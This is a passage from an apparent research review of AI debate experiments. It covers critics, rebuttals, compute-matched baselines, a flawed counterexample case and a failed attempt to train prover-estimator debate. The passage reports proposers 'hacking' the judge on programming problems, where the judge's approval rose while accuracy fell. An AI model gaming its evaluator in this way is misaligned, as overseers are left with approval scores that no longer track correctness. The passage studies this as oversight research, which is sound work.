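Without a critic, favouring the judge's preferred solutions raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reduced this hacking of the judge on both programming and Lean, and the proposer's accuracy improved. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and the puzzles but hurt on Lean.

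Strengthening the critic made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three. A small benefit could have gone unnoticed because the estimates become noisier as the selection becomes stricter. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging critique added little except on programming with rebuttals.

The researchers also checked whether debate helped only by adding text. They let a lone proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate transcript contained. This raised accuracy in every domain, but debate still did better on programming and the puzzles. On Lean, extra thinking did better, perhaps because a proof needs a long sequence of dependent steps. The comparison favors debate because it matches the length of a single transcript, whereas the scores in the debate conditions draw on many critiques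 of each solution.

In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples, a program used a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right after one critique, but 0% after another. The critique that got 0% described a centre with two neighbours and said that visiting both takes 4 steps on average, while the formula gives 6. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct average is 5, so the critique was wrong as well as the formula. The judge was convinced by a specific but incorrect number, which happened to lead to the right verdict.

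The finding that an ordinary critic is enough conflicts with two results from real training. Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic. Wu and colleagues also found that trained critics worked better than fixed ones. The results may differ because choosing among 50 samples only finds tricks that the model already uses sometimes, while a proposer in training has thousands of attempts to discover what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't capture habits that spread from one question to another. The method also costs about $500 per question for the debaters alone, which makes it too expensive to run on many questions or with many more turns.

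### Training on a more elaborate debate

The experiments above used short exchanges about a single answer. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into subclaims and the other gives each subclaim a probability. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories, and a stronger model checked the final subclaims.

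Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities were often near 50% even though it could read the story. The prover's rewards remained around or below zero, and its behaviour barely changed. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that rules which reward honesty in theory may not produce it through ordinary training, and that the failure isn't just a matter of scale. The second conclusion goes further than their evidence. In the main setup, the prover was updated only every fifth round for at most 100 rounds, so it received at most about 20 updates. The models also couldn't yet break a claim into sensible parts, so their results don't show whether a capable model would do so honestly.
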